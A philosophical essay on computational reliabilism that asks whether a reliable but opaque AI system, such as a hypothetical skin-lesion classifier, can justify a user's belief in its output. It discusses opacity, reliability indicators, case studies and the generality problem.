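# Computational reliabilism and justified deference to opaque AI reasoning

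## Opaque systems and what it takes to justify a belief

Computational reliabilism is the philosophical view that a person can be justified in believing a computer system's output because the system is reliable, even if nobody can follow how the system produced it. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) developed the view for computer simulations, and *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extended it to machine learning. Some critics want the system's workings to be open to inspection, while others want the believer to have her own reasons for the belief. These two demands are easy to confuse.

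Suppose a hospital buys a model that classifies photographs of skin. Before the sale, the developers tested it on 1,000 photographs of moles that already had a firm diagnosis, and it was right about 950 of them. A doctor photographs a patient's mole, and the screen shows one word, "benign". She has looked at the mole herself and has no firm view either way, but she comes to believe it is benign because of the word on the screen. Nobody, including the people who built the model, can say why it gave that answer for that photograph.

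Her belief is epistemically justified if she holds it properly from the point of view of truth. The belief might calm the patient or save the cost of a biopsy, but these benefits do not justify it in this sense. A justified belief can also be false. A doctor who had followed the model through the whole test would have ended up with fifty false beliefs, and arguably she would have held them as properly as her true ones.

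### What opacity is

Most writers on the subject start from a definition by the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". These elements are the steps that matter to justifying the result. On this definition, opacity is relative to a person and a time, so the same process can be opaque to one person and clear to another.

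Humphreys was answering the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that computer simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. He thought opacity was new because, before the 1940s, no theoretical science had automated the route from theory to application in a way that left people with no access to parts of it.

He compared the situation with a mathematical proof, mainly to make a point about the word "relevant". One reader may count a step as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds the same step so trivial that she would leave it out. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, took the comparison further. Mathematicians can survey a proof, that is, go through it and check it, and on Durán's reading this is how they justify the theorem. They cannot survey a large computation, because a simulation runs through so many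 steps, so fast, that no person or group could examine them all.

Humphreys also defined a stronger notion. A process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. This impossibility is practical. In a 2004 book that Durán quotes, Humphreys imagined slowing a computation down until a person could examine each step, and concluded that the process would then become transparent, so the need for speed was what made it opaque. Durán and Formanek likewise read "impossible" in a common-sense way. People lack the time, space and mental capacity to check every step, although doing so would involve no contradiction.

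The word "opaque" is also used for two conditions that are much easier to fix. If the company that built the skin model keeps its internal numbers secret, it could disclose them. If the doctor has never studied how such models work, a course would help. Durán and Formanek illustrate the second condition with a program that prints a greeting. The program is not opaque to someone who knows the processor's circuits and writes it in machine code, because she can justify every step from what she already knows. Humphreys's plain definition of opacity covers both conditions, since neither an auditor denied access to the numbers nor an untrained user knows the relevant elements. His stronger definition excludes them. The doctor using the skin model faces the stronger kind of opacity, because even with every number published and years of training, she could not work through the computation and learn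 why it classified this mole as benign.

Ordinary division of labour is different again, because even if no single member of a large scientific collaboration understands the whole argument, somebody understands each part. Humphreys noted the parallel and held that opacity in computation has very different sources. Durán and Formanek report that the philosopher Julian Newman saw opacity as a symptom of poor software engineering and held that well-built modular software does not suffer from it. They reply that good engineering practice itself hides lower-level details from the people who write the higher levels. Newman's remedy looks weaker still for a trained model like the doctor's. Its code could be short, tidy and well documented, and the model would be just as opaque, because the opacity lies in the numbers that training produced.

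Humphreys's definition leaves unclear what a "relevant element" is and what it would take to know one, as Beisbart (2021) pointed out in *Opacity thought through*. If the elements are large chunks of the computation, they are plainly relevant, but there are few of them and a scientist can know their results, so the process no longer counts as opaque. If they are single additions, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Durán and Formanek avoid this dilemma by defining opacity as a lack of access to the steps and an inability to survey them all. Under their definition, no person can check the whole computation by hand, however it is divided. The model for this is Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, which relied on a computer to establish a property of more than 1,000 configurations.

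Beisbart thinks this is still too narrow, and the skin model example suggests he is right. A clerk who checked every multiplication behind the word "benign" and found no mistake would know that the machine did its arithmetic properly, but not whether the mole is benign or what in the photograph led to the answer. Slowing the computation down, as Humphreys imagined, would not help with either. Beisbart proposes that a method is more opaque the harder people find it to know and understand why its outcomes come about. Opacity then comes in degrees, and this definition fits what bothers people about the doctor's case better than a count of unchecked steps does. Either version will do for the argument that follows.

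The sceptic argues that to be justified in believing a result, a person must be able to survey the process that led to it. Nobody can do this for most scientific computing, so nobody is justified in believing its results. Durán and Formanek compare this to an older worry about mathematics, where people claim to know things about every natural number although nobody can go through them all. They accept that most scientific computing can't be surveyed, but reject the requirement that it must be. That requirement assumes that a person gets justification for a result by inspecting how it came about, which an influential theory of justification denies.

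### Justification with and without reasons in mind

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, assumes that some process or property makes a justified belief justified. He does not assume that the believer has a justification, in the sense of an argument or a set of reasons she could give on request. He leaves open whether she knows that her belief is justified and whether she could say what justifies it.

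Goldman insisted that whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it. In one of his examples, a man called Nelson believes a very complicated mathematical truth. His belief could not be false, since mathematical truths could not have been otherwise, but he reached it by hopelessly confused reasoning, and no one would call him justified. Goldman gave several such counterexamples, including one in which a brain surgeon accidentally induces a belief in a patient. The theories he was criticising ignored how a belief was formed, and in each case it was formed in a faulty way.

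Goldman's process reliabilism is an account of what makes one way of forming beliefs sound and another faulty. In the simplified version that Frise (2018) gives in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, a belief is justified if and only if a reliable belief-forming process produces it, and a process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Frise criticizes the theory but grants that it fits common judgements about perception and guessing.

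A child who sees a cup on the table in good light believes it is there. She knows nothing about retinas, has never had an eye test, and could not argue that her eyes are trustworthy, yet it would be strange to call her belief unjustified. According to process reliabilism, it is justified because seeing things at close range in good light mostly produces true beliefs. If she guesses that there is a biscuit in a closed tin and happens to be right, her belief is true but unjustified, because guessing does not usually produce true beliefs. Process reliabilism also has a version about knowledge. In its simplest form, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, a person knows something when they believe it, it is true, and a reliable process produced the belief.

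According to Frise, Goldman allowed two readings of "tends" when he introduced the term. Reliability could be the actual long-run frequency of true beliefs, or it could be a propensity, which also covers what the process would produce in cases that never arise. The skin model's 950 out of 1,000 is a count from one test. It is evidence of reliability in either sense, but it is not reliability itself, and it could mislead, as a run of good luck can mislead about a bad archer.

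The belief is the doctor's, so the process that produces it includes her as well as the model. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, conclude that the relevant reliability is relative to the person forming the belief. Their examples are image-recognition systems, including devices for spotting melanoma and a robot whose display might read "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may take that reading as settling the matter, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable process for another.

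Process reliabilism is a form of externalism, the view that facts to which the believer has no access can justify a belief. On Frise's account of externalism, two people could be mentally alike and yet differ in what they are justified in believing. For example, a second doctor in another hospital might use the same skin model with a camera whose colour fault makes the model wrong half the time. Neither doctor has heard of the fault. Both have read the same sales leaflet, both see the word "benign", and they form the same belief with the same care. For the process reliabilist, only the first doctor is justified.

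Many people find that verdict unfair to the second doctor, who did nothing that the first did not do. Their reaction reflects internalism, the view that what justifies a belief must be something the believer has in mind or can call to mind. Internalists hold that the two doctors are justified to the same degree, since they have the same things in mind. That degree depends on what those things are. A doctor who remembers that the model was right in 950 of 1,000 test cases has the beginnings of an argument for trusting it. On this view, a doctor who has never heard of any test and simply trusts the model has very little justification, however good the model is. Externalists object that this standard would also deny the child justified beliefs about her cup until she could argue that her eyesight is reliable.

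### Two meanings of "internal"

Writers on AI also use "internal" in another sense, and an account can be internal in one sense but not the other. Durán contrasts epistemologies that are internal to the algorithm with his own, which is external to it. He identifies the internal kind with transparency, which means showing which functions, variables or steps inside a system produced its output.

Durán's main illustration is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers for links between drugs and diseases. A team led by Peter Richardson used it to identify baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. An advocate of transparency would justify the team's belief in the result by tracing how the system reached it. The system's knowledge graph, a map of the relations it has extracted, helps with this. It shows baricitinib as acting on several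 biological targets connected with infection and inflammation, and some rival drugs as acting on only one of them. Durán instead justifies the belief by the system's reliability, which he grounds in factors such as testing, sound scientific practice and expert scrutiny.

In this vocabulary a test score is external, because it sits outside the workings of the model. But if a doctor has the score in mind, it is internal in the older sense. In a footnote, Schmidt and Blatt distinguish justification that is internal or external to the believer from evidence about factors internal or external to the computational system. They classify computational reliabilism as a hybrid on both counts, partly because Durán and Formanek expect people to give reasons for thinking a process reliable, which Goldman's theory does not require.

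The doctor's example shows how either can occur without the other. Suppose she has studied how the developers tested the skin model. She knows how they chose the 1,000 photographs, has checked that they resemble the ones she takes, and can explain all this to a colleague. She has reasons in mind for trusting the model's answer, but she still doesn't know how the model works.

Now suppose that the hospital replaces the model with a page of printed rules about colour, outline and width, simple enough for anyone to follow. A nurse applies them and passes on the verdict "benign". The doctor doesn't know that the page exists. Every step that led to the verdict can be inspected, but the doctor isn't aware of any reason to think the verdict is right or wrong.

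Durán's definition of justification by transparency blurs the line a little. It requires that someone has shown the algorithm's path to the output, which is a condition on the algorithm, and that the believer has reasons to think this path is the real one. His definition of justification by reliability requires only that a reliable algorithm produced the output, regardless of the believer's state of mind.

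If Durán's defense of computational reliabilism shows that nobody needs to inspect the skin model's inner workings, he has answered the advocate of transparency. An internalist can accept that conclusion and still ask what reason the doctor has to trust the model, though the internalist may accept a test report as an answer. Showing that users need no reasons at all takes a separate argument, which has to address cases like the second doctor's.

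Two questions about the doctor therefore need separate answers. The first is whether the model's reliability is enough to justify her belief, or whether she or someone else must also have reasons to think it reliable. The second is whether adding an explanation to the screen, such as a coloured patch over the part of the mole that supposedly influenced the result most, would give her more justification or only make her feel that she has more.

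A reliabilist who says yes to the first can still say yes to an explanation, but only if it makes her beliefs true more often, for instance by helping her tell some of the fifty wrong answers from the 950 right ones. If the coloured patch looks equally convincing on right and wrong answers, it can raise her confidence without making her more likely to be right.

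## How computational reliabilism justifies believing an opaque system

Goldman compared reliable processes to good espresso machines. A good machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, but a good cup from a bad machine is luck. Durán and Formanek applied the comparison to computer simulations. After one correct result, a scientist with a reliable simulation is more likely to get another than a scientist whose unreliable simulation was right by luck, even if neither can follow the computation.

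### The theory for simulations

Durán and Formanek's 2018 definition follows the form of Goldman's definition of justified belief: if S's believing p at time t results from m, then S's belief in p at t is justified. S is a person, p is a statement about the results of a simulation, and m is a reliable computer simulation. The statement can be narrow (the results show that the Republicans have won) or broad (the results are accurate enough for their intended use). For example, an epidemiologist whose simulation puts the peak of a flu epidemic in February is justified in believing it will peak then if the simulation is reliable, even though nobody could check all the simulation's steps.

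A sceptic can then ask whether the processes that make the simulation reliable are themselves reliable. Durán and Formanek give the example of Schelling's model of segregation, which needs a random starting arrangement. If the program's random-number generator is faulty and the arrangement isn't random, nobody should trust the result, however well the rest of the program works. The generator may be just as opaque as the simulation. Trust in one result therefore depends on a chain of reliable processes.

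Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to inspect that chain, only that the processes actually be reliable. Durán and Formanek objected that this doesn't explain why scientists bother to check their simulations, or how much each kind of check is worth. So they proceed in two steps. A researcher can be justified in believing a result without first justifying her reliance on the simulation. But she has to give reasons for holding that a particular checking procedure is reliable. They admit they cannot say where the chain of checks ends.

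They list four sources of reliability, and the strongest is verification and validation. Verification establishes that the program correctly solves the equations the scientists meant it to solve. For the flu simulation, this includes looking for mistakes in the code and input data, and for numerical errors that arise when a computer replaces smooth change with small steps. Validation establishes how well the model matches the real world for its intended use, for instance by comparing the simulated epidemic with measurements from real ones.

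Where theory and data are too thin for that, researchers can use robustness analysis, which means building several different models of the same thing and seeing which results they share. Marco Ajelli and colleagues did this with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. The first represented individual people and their contacts. The second divided the map into cells, linked them by travel, and assumed that people within a group mix evenly. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but in the second, 5% to 10% more of the population was infected. Durán and Formanek conclude that researchers are justified in believing the results on timing. That seems a little hasty, because the two simulations had identical starting conditions, so their agreement could not have exposed a mistake in them.

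Builders of simulations also rely on a history of successful and failed implementations. A programmer simulating a network can try it as a ring and as a star, see which performs better, and add the result to what the field knows. A technique's long record of success gives some reason to trust the next program that uses it, though that reason may not hold in a different domain.

Expert knowledge is the fourth source. Experts choose the assumptions that go into a simulation and judge whether its results are plausible. Durán and Formanek call it a rather weak source on its own, because one expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic. But they say it matters more than validation in climate science, because data there are scarce. They offer no measure of how much reliability each source contributes.

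### The version for machine learning

Verification requires someone to have written down what the program should compute. The epidemiologist can check whether her code solves her equations. Nobody wrote down equations for what makes a mole benign before the developers trained the skin model, so there is much less to verify it against. The justification for believing the skin model therefore comes mostly from validation, which in this case means its 950 correct answers out of 1,000. Durán thinks that high accuracy and low error rates are not enough, because they show how well an algorithm performs but not whether it is adequate for scientific purposes.

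His chapter on machine learning (preprint 2025, published 2026) gives two definitions. Definition 1 is the transparency view, which requires someone to have shown how the algorithm reached the output. Under Definition 2, which is his own, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A reliable system is one whose outputs are true most of the time, and to achieve this its makers must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained it according to a range of reliability indicators.

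Durán uses "true" loosely, to cover outputs that are scientifically valid or that represent something correctly. He follows the philosopher Catherine Elgin in counting an output as true if it is adequate for the purpose at hand. The preprint also listed outputs that a person can "epistemically trust", but the published chapter drops that phrase, which is an improvement because whether to trust the output is the question at issue.

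The published chapter also replaces the preprint's "algorithm" with "algorithmic system". This widens what has to be reliable, because the chapter counts the people and practices around the program as part of the system. In the hospital, the system could include the camera and staff training as well as the model.

Another change from 2018 is that the definition now uses "if and only if", which makes reliability necessary for justification as well as sufficient. Taken literally, this is too strong. Suppose an unreliable skin model classifies a mole as benign and a biopsy confirms it. The doctor is then justified in believing that the mole is benign. Durán presumably means that she cannot be justified by the output alone unless the system is reliable, and the definition is plausible on that reading.

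Reliability indicators replace the four earlier sources. Durán introduces them with the example of a microscope, which people trust because its makers applied the laws of optics, the observer knows what she is looking at, and a community of scientists can accept or reject what she reports. He sorts the indicators for algorithms into three types, each containing many particular practices, which he calls tokens.

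The first type is technical performance, which covers accuracy and error rates, how developers collected and cleaned the data, which architecture they chose, and whether they tested the system on data unlike its training data. It now also includes two indicators from 2018, validation and the history of implementations. Durán also finds indicators of unreliability in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses after inadequate software testing. Its error messages were cryptic, its operators weren't trained to interpret them, and it had no backup safety mechanism. He counts each of these facts as an indicator.

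The second type is scientific practice, the degree to which accepted concepts, theories and expert knowledge are built into a system. Experts contribute even when they can't program, as biologists did to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Their choices can also make a system fit one place better than others. Durán suspects that this happened to IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched, or came close to, the local clinicians' best diagnosis. These results are hard to compare with its success in the United States because, as he notes, reporters found that many of IBM's claims were exaggerated.

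Durán calls the third type the social construction of reliability. It consists of public and scientific scrutiny: debate over the outputs, attempts to replicate them, and checks on whether they fit with what scientists already accept. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which applies the theory to teams of people and machines, describes these as practices that keep reliability "contestable, auditable, and corrigible over time". None of the four sources of reliability from 2018 matches this type exactly, although expert knowledge comes close.

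Durán illustrates why scrutiny matters with a network, discussed by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of pneumonia patients. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk. This was statistically accurate, but physicians assumed the system was predicting what would happen if every patient got the same care, when care differed with the patient's background. Durán takes the case to show that doctors can be right to question a system that does well on technical performance and scientific practice.

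### Why a past record is not enough

In 2018 Durán and Formanek left open whether a simulation's reliability is the frequency of its true results or its propensity to produce them. By the time of the chapter, Durán preferred propensity, agreeing with the philosopher William Alston that a reliable method "would usually deliver favorable results over an appropriate range of cases". *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) still describes the theory as frequentist at its core.

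Durán argues for the preference only briefly and calls the difference unproblematic for the purposes of the chapter, but his theory needs the preference. He wants careful testing and building to count even for a system that went into use this morning and has no record. Such care can make future successes more likely, even though it adds none to a past record. A record can also come from cases unlike those in which people use the system. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) points out that justification depends on an algorithm's reliability where people actually use it, which is often lower than its accuracy on a curated test set.

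The drawback is that nobody can observe a propensity, so the claim that the skin model would do as well on the doctor's own patients is an inference from its test. The inference also depends on what counts as an "appropriate range" of cases, which Durán does not spell out. He also writes that if failures persist over time, the propensity shifts and the algorithm becomes unreliable. But on a propensity view, a run of failures is normally evidence that the system was already less reliable than people thought. The system becomes unreliable only if something in it or its surroundings changes.

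### Two cases

Durán treats BenevolentAI, the drug-search system that Richardson's team used to identify baricitinib for COVID-19, as a success. On technical performance, he points to its search method, Best First Search, which has a good record of finding promising paths through graphs. On scientific practice, he points to the accepted theory built into the system, such as biological models that relate genes to the effects of drugs.

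The scrutiny came after the announcement. Baricitinib blocks JAK1 and JAK2, two proteins that cells use to pass on signals. In 2020, Ennio Favalli and others warned that this would weaken the body's interferon response to viruses. Patients, especially those with weak immune systems, could then fall ill with other infections, such as herpes, that might in some cases harm them more than COVID-19. According to Durán, Richardson's team largely accepted the point, and with it a limit on the conditions under which the system was reliable. Further laboratory tests then supported the team's original belief about the drug.

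This shows how scrutiny can narrow a claim without overturning it. It is less clear that it shows BenevolentAI to be reliable under Definition 2, which requires most outputs to be true. Durán describes one output in detail and gives no figure for how many of the system's other suggestions held up. A system that searches for drug candidates could be useful even if only one suggestion in twenty worked, but at that rate nobody would be justified in believing a suggestion just because the system made it. The laboratory tests supported the belief about baricitinib directly, and they would have done so even if a chemist had suggested the drug.

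Durán partly recognises this when he imagines BenevolentAI*, a version with the same output but no biomedical theory built in. He calls such systems "just a bunch of data analysis". He says researchers would not be justified in believing its suggestion at face value, but could be after clinical trials and comparison with what medicine already knows about COVID-19. He adds that this moves the reliability from the system to the people who interpret its output.

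His contrasting case is a face classifier. In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, Wu and Zhang (2016) trained four kinds of classifier to tell criminals from non-criminals, using photographs of 1,856 real people, nearly half of whom they described as convicted criminals. They reported that all four performed well and took this as evidence that inferring criminality from faces is valid. The best known of the four was a convolutional neural network, which learns its own features from images.

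Durán reports the network's score as 0.954 and mistakenly concludes that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly. The score is an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The network gives each photograph a number, higher for "more likely criminal", and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph from the criminal group gets a higher number than a randomly chosen one from the other group. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

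The AUC measures how well the network ranks photographs, while the share it classifies correctly also depends on a cut-off. Suppose two criminals score 0.9 and 0.6 and two non-criminals score 0.5 and 0.4. The ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 1. A cut-off of 0.55 classifies all four correctly, but a cut-off of 0.95 classifies everybody as a non-criminal, which is right for only half of them. Synced's *automated inference on criminality using face images* (2017), a news site's summary of the paper, reports an accuracy of 89.51% and lists the AUC results separately. The network therefore got about one photograph in ten wrong, whereas Durán's reading implies one in twenty. By his count, about 1,120 of the people had no conviction, so a program that always answered "non-criminal" would have been right about 60% of the time.

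His argument still holds after the correction, since an accuracy of nearly 90% would still impress most people. As a check, Wu and Zhang retrained the network on the same photographs with the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" assigned at random, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing gives. This makes it unlikely that the network had memorised its data, but the test can't show that the pattern the network found has anything to do with crime. If the photographs of the two groups had differed in some irrelevant way, the network could have learned that difference, and the test would have come out the same.

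The classifier fails on scientific practice. Durán points out that its two categories have no connection with criminal psychology, social research on crime, or the laws that determine who counts as a criminal. The labels record whom the courts convicted and whom the police wanted, so even a network that matched every label would not justify believing that the person in a photograph *is a criminal*. Durán compares the classifier to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move.

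The classifier does no better on social scrutiny. The paper drew heavy criticism. The researchers' reply, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, agrees that AI research needs policing, but complains that some critics misrepresented their motives and says the work was meant only for academic discussion. Criticism is weaker evidence than a failed replication, so most of the case against the classifier has to come from its categories.

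### Two claims that need separating

According to Durán, a person's face by itself can't justify Wu and Zhang in concluding that he is a criminal, however accurate their algorithm is. A reliabilist can't quite say that, because if the classifier tended to be right across the appropriate range of cases, beliefs based on it would be justified under the first half of Definition 2, even without a theory of crime.

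The trouble is that the theory contains two claims:

- A person is justified in believing an output because the system is reliable.
- People are justified in *calling* the system reliable because of the indicators.

The first claim is about the system and would be true or false even if nobody had ever examined it, whereas the second is about evidence. An untested skin model might happen to be excellent, in which case the doctor's belief is justified under the first claim, but under the second nobody is entitled to say so. A model with every indicator in place might still perform badly. People would then reasonably call it reliable, but the doctor's belief would lack the justification they attribute to it.

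Definition 2 joins the two claims by requiring that the makers of a reliable system followed the indicators. Durán goes further in the abstract of a 2023 preprint, writing that we have justification for believing an output "when we have identified the appropriate reliability indicators". Goldman's theory does not require people to identify such indicators.

Durán's description of the indicators as "conferring" reliability is also unclear, because he doesn't commit himself on how they do it. Some indicators cause reliability, as when clean training data makes a better model. Others only reveal it, as when a test on 1,000 photographs measures a model without changing it. Debate can do both, since it can expose a weakness and prompt the makers to fix it, which Durán says happened with BenevolentAI.

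Keeping the claims apart gives a better account of the face classifier. Its accuracy on one set of photographs is some evidence that it is reliable. But it has no link to knowledge about crime, which is a reason to doubt that it would be as accurate on other people, photographed elsewhere, under other laws. The missing indicators count against the claim that the system is reliable because they bear on how often it would be right. This is weaker than what Durán says, because enough good evidence from new cases could in principle outweigh the missing indicators. I think a reliabilist has to accept that, even though the example is uncomfortable.

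The 2026 work on teams of people and machines states the theory more cautiously. In this version, the reliability of a process gives a person "defeasible reasons" to use its outputs in acting and deliberating, meaning reasons that further information could defeat. This is easier to defend than Definition 2, but it raises the internalist's question of whether a user can have such reasons without knowing that the process is reliable.

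### Alvarado's three challenges

In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) raises three difficulties that he thinks threaten the theory both as a general epistemology for computing and as a practical answer to opacity.

Computational reliabilism must explain how justification passes from an indicator of reliability to a belief in a system's output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* compares the passing of justification between beliefs to catching measles through close contact. Best First Search's good record at searching graphs supports the belief that BenevolentAI searched its own graph well. It doesn't obviously support the belief that baricitinib helps COVID-19 patients, because a good search of an inaccurate graph can still select an ineffective drug.

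A defender can answer this fairly well for some indicators. Testing a system on a fair sample of cases gives direct evidence of how often its outputs are true. For other indicators, such as expert involvement or open debate, the defender would have to show that systems with them tend to be right more often than systems without them. Durán gives examples to support this empirical claim but doesn't compare the two groups. The second step of the 2018 theory already required something like this, since people had to give reasons for thinking a source of reliability was itself reliable.

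Alvarado also objects that endogenous features, those inside an artefact, may be indispensable to its reliability. A thermometer is accurate because of what is in the tube, regardless of any certificates that come with it. The obvious reply is that the features that make a thing reliable need not be the ones that justify believing that it is reliable. A nurse can trust a thermometer that the hospital calibrates every year without knowing what is in the tube.

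That reply is good but incomplete. Durán says that his theory doesn't depend on revealing a system's internal mechanisms, yet he prefers BenevolentAI to BenevolentAI* because of the medical knowledge it contains, and to know that, somebody must have looked inside. He also lists the choice of architecture as an indicator. A defender can still distinguish knowing how people designed a system from tracing how it reached a particular output, and opacity rules out only the second. This distinction works for a knowledge graph that people can read. It helps less with the skin model, where the design documents describe a general-purpose network and whatever it has learned about moles is stored in numbers that nobody can interpret. For systems like that, the indicators of scientific practice apply to little beyond the choice of data and labels.

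The last challenge is that if nobody can explain a system's answers, nobody can explain its errors either. A team that knows a model fails on blurred photographs can warn people about them, but a team that knows only the failure rate can't say whether that rate will rise with next month's patients.

The defender's best reply here is that reliabilism was never meant to explain errors. Durán accepts that reliable algorithms will sometimes compute wrong results, and testing can estimate how often without showing why. (Rare but grave errors are a separate worry, and Durán has proposed further conditions to prevent them.) Such an estimate is enough as long as the cases stay similar. But it isn't enough to establish a propensity, which concerns cases that haven't come up, because a record of unexplained errors gives little idea of which changes would cause more of them. Defining reliability as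 a propensity instead of a frequency made the theory more plausible, but it also gave its defenders more to prove. This seems to me the hardest of the three challenges to answer.

### When the indicators disagree

Durán acknowledges that he has no complete answer to how indicators should be weighed, which takes precedence, or what to do when they conflict. He holds that their importance comes in degrees and depends on the context, the goals and values at stake, and the habits of the community that builds and uses the system. He also expects the list to change as old indicators lose their appeal and new ones emerge.

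Indicators of reliability often conflict, and the chapter handles this in different ways. Wu and Zhang's classifier did well on technical performance but badly on the rest, and Durán treats those failures as decisive. He states that technical performance and scientific practice are each necessary. BenevolentAI* also lacks scientific practice, but he allows later assessment by the medical community to make up for it. Perhaps the difference is that a drug can go through a clinical trial, while it's hard to imagine a trial that would establish that a face is criminal. If so, the deciding factor is whether people can check the outputs independently, and he might have said so.

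Suppose the skin model still scores 95% on a second, larger test, but a group of dermatologists objects that its training data combined two conditions that they treat differently. On the 2018 ranking, the test results should usually outweigh expert opinion. On the 2026 version, the objection concerns scientific practice, which is necessary, so it might disqualify the model or only count against it. Two hospitals could therefore read the same evidence and make opposite decisions about buying the model without either breaking a rule that Durán has stated.

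## What a test score says about a single answer

The developers of the skin model measured its success rate over 1,000 photographs, but the doctor has a single photograph of her patient's mole. To apply that rate to her patient's case, someone has to decide which group of cases the case belongs to. Statisticians call this group the reference class, and the choice can matter a great deal.

Suppose the developers sort the test photographs by type of mole. The model was right about 882 of the 900 photographs of common types, or 98%, and 68 of the 100 photographs of rare types, which adds up to the same 950 out of 1,000. If the patient's mole is of a rare type, the verdict comes from a model that is right 95% of the time overall but 68% of the time on moles like this one. Both figures are correct, so a reliabilist has to decide which one determines whether deferring to the verdict is justified.

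### One answer, many classes

Philosophers call this the generality problem. Goldman noticed it in 1979, and Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) turned it into the best-known objection to his theory. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. The chain of events that led from the tree to her belief happened only once. Reliability is a tendency, so a chain that happens once can't have it. The reliabilist must mean that some *type* of process the chain belongs to is reliable.

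But the chain belongs to many types, which can differ in reliability. Smith looked through a window and identified a maple by its leaves. Her method counts as forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and as recognising a maple by its leaves, which is probably more reliable. It also counts as identifying a tree's species from behind a solid obstruction, which is generally hopeless.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general rule, so that nobody picks the type case by case to get the verdict they already wanted. The rule must sort beliefs plausibly into better and worse justified ones. It must also stay reliabilist, which excludes types like "belief based on adequate evidence", because with such a type the quality of the evidence would determine whether a belief is justified and the success rate would make no difference. Without such a rule,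 they argue, reliabilism is about as informative as the claim that the suitable type of horse wins the race.

Computational reliabilism has the same problem. Durán's definition requires that a system's outputs be true most of the time, and whether a system meets it can depend on which outputs are counted. Both 95% and 68% are more than half, so Durán could reply that the doctor is justified either way. But the hundred rare photographs could include a dozen of one type on which the model was right only four times. If the patient's mole is of that type, whether the doctor's belief is justified depends entirely on which class is used.

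### Ways of choosing the class

Goldman used everyday categories, contrasting perception, memory and good reasoning with guesswork and wishful thinking. Conee and Feldman object that such categories are too broad. A quick glance into a garden can justify the belief that there is a tree in it, but not a belief about how many leaves the tree has. "Consulting the skin model" is too broad in the same way.

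Making the class as narrow as possible doesn't work either. Suppose it contains only cases in which exactly the same features of the input lead to exactly the same belief. Conee and Feldman imagine Jones, who looks at a leaf with a pattern of notches that only elms have. He counts the notches, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because he has decided, for no reason, that nine is the magic number for elms. Every case in this narrow class involves an elm, so the class has a perfect record, and by this standard his belief is as well justified as a botanist's.

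Trained models can be right for poor reasons. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a survey of the field by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, describes a classifier that told wolves from huskies partly by whether there was snow in the background. It would appear very accurate on photographs of wolves in snow.

The philosopher James Beebe tried to use statistics to find a class between these extremes. According to Kampa's *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Beebe's proposal groups cases together only if they involve the same kind of problem, the same procedure for solving it and the same kind of system. Among the classes that meet these conditions, Beebe picks the broadest one that cannot be divided into parts with different success rates.

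This works for the skin model at first. The full set of 1,000 photographs fails the test because the rate is 98% for common moles and 68% for rare ones. Splitting the rare ones by day of the week presumably changes nothing, so the day is irrelevant. If nothing else changes the rate either, the patient's mole belongs with the hundred rare ones, and its figure is 68%.

Julian Dutant and Erik Olsson found that Beebe's rule fails because some further division always changes the rate. The hundred rare photographs, for example, can be divided into the 68 that the model got right and the 32 that it got wrong, with rates of 100% and 0%. The rule then has to pick one of those two groups. Every true answer therefore comes from a perfectly reliable process and every false one from a perfectly unreliable process, so reliability becomes the same thing as truth. Banning classes that mention the outcome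 doesn't help much, because other properties can track the outcome without mentioning it. For Smith's maple, one such property is "occurring near DNA of a kind found only in maples".

Kampa's solution is to count a narrower class separately only if it differs in the problem, the procedure or the system. Grouping the right answers together doesn't meet that condition, so a process that has produced three true beliefs and two false ones is right three times in five. But the skin model runs the same program on every photograph. If rare moles pose the same problem as common ones, the figure for rare moles goes back up to 95%, and the distinction the doctor needed is lost. Kampa considers a similar objection about good and bad viewing conditions and replies that problems differ partly by their inputs, so a change in surroundings can change the problem. That probably means rare moles can be counted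 separately, but it doesn't settle how different two inputs must be to pose different problems, which is very close to the question he started with.

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman proposes keeping the type of process broad and restricting the range of cases over which one measures its success. According to Grote and colleagues, he holds that an output need only be reliable in a local range of circumstances. A measure of similarity fixes the range, which must be large enough that success within it is no accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* likewise distinguishes local reliability, in scenarios linked to the one in question, from global reliability, across all or many uses of a process. Goldman's 1986 account of knowledge required both.

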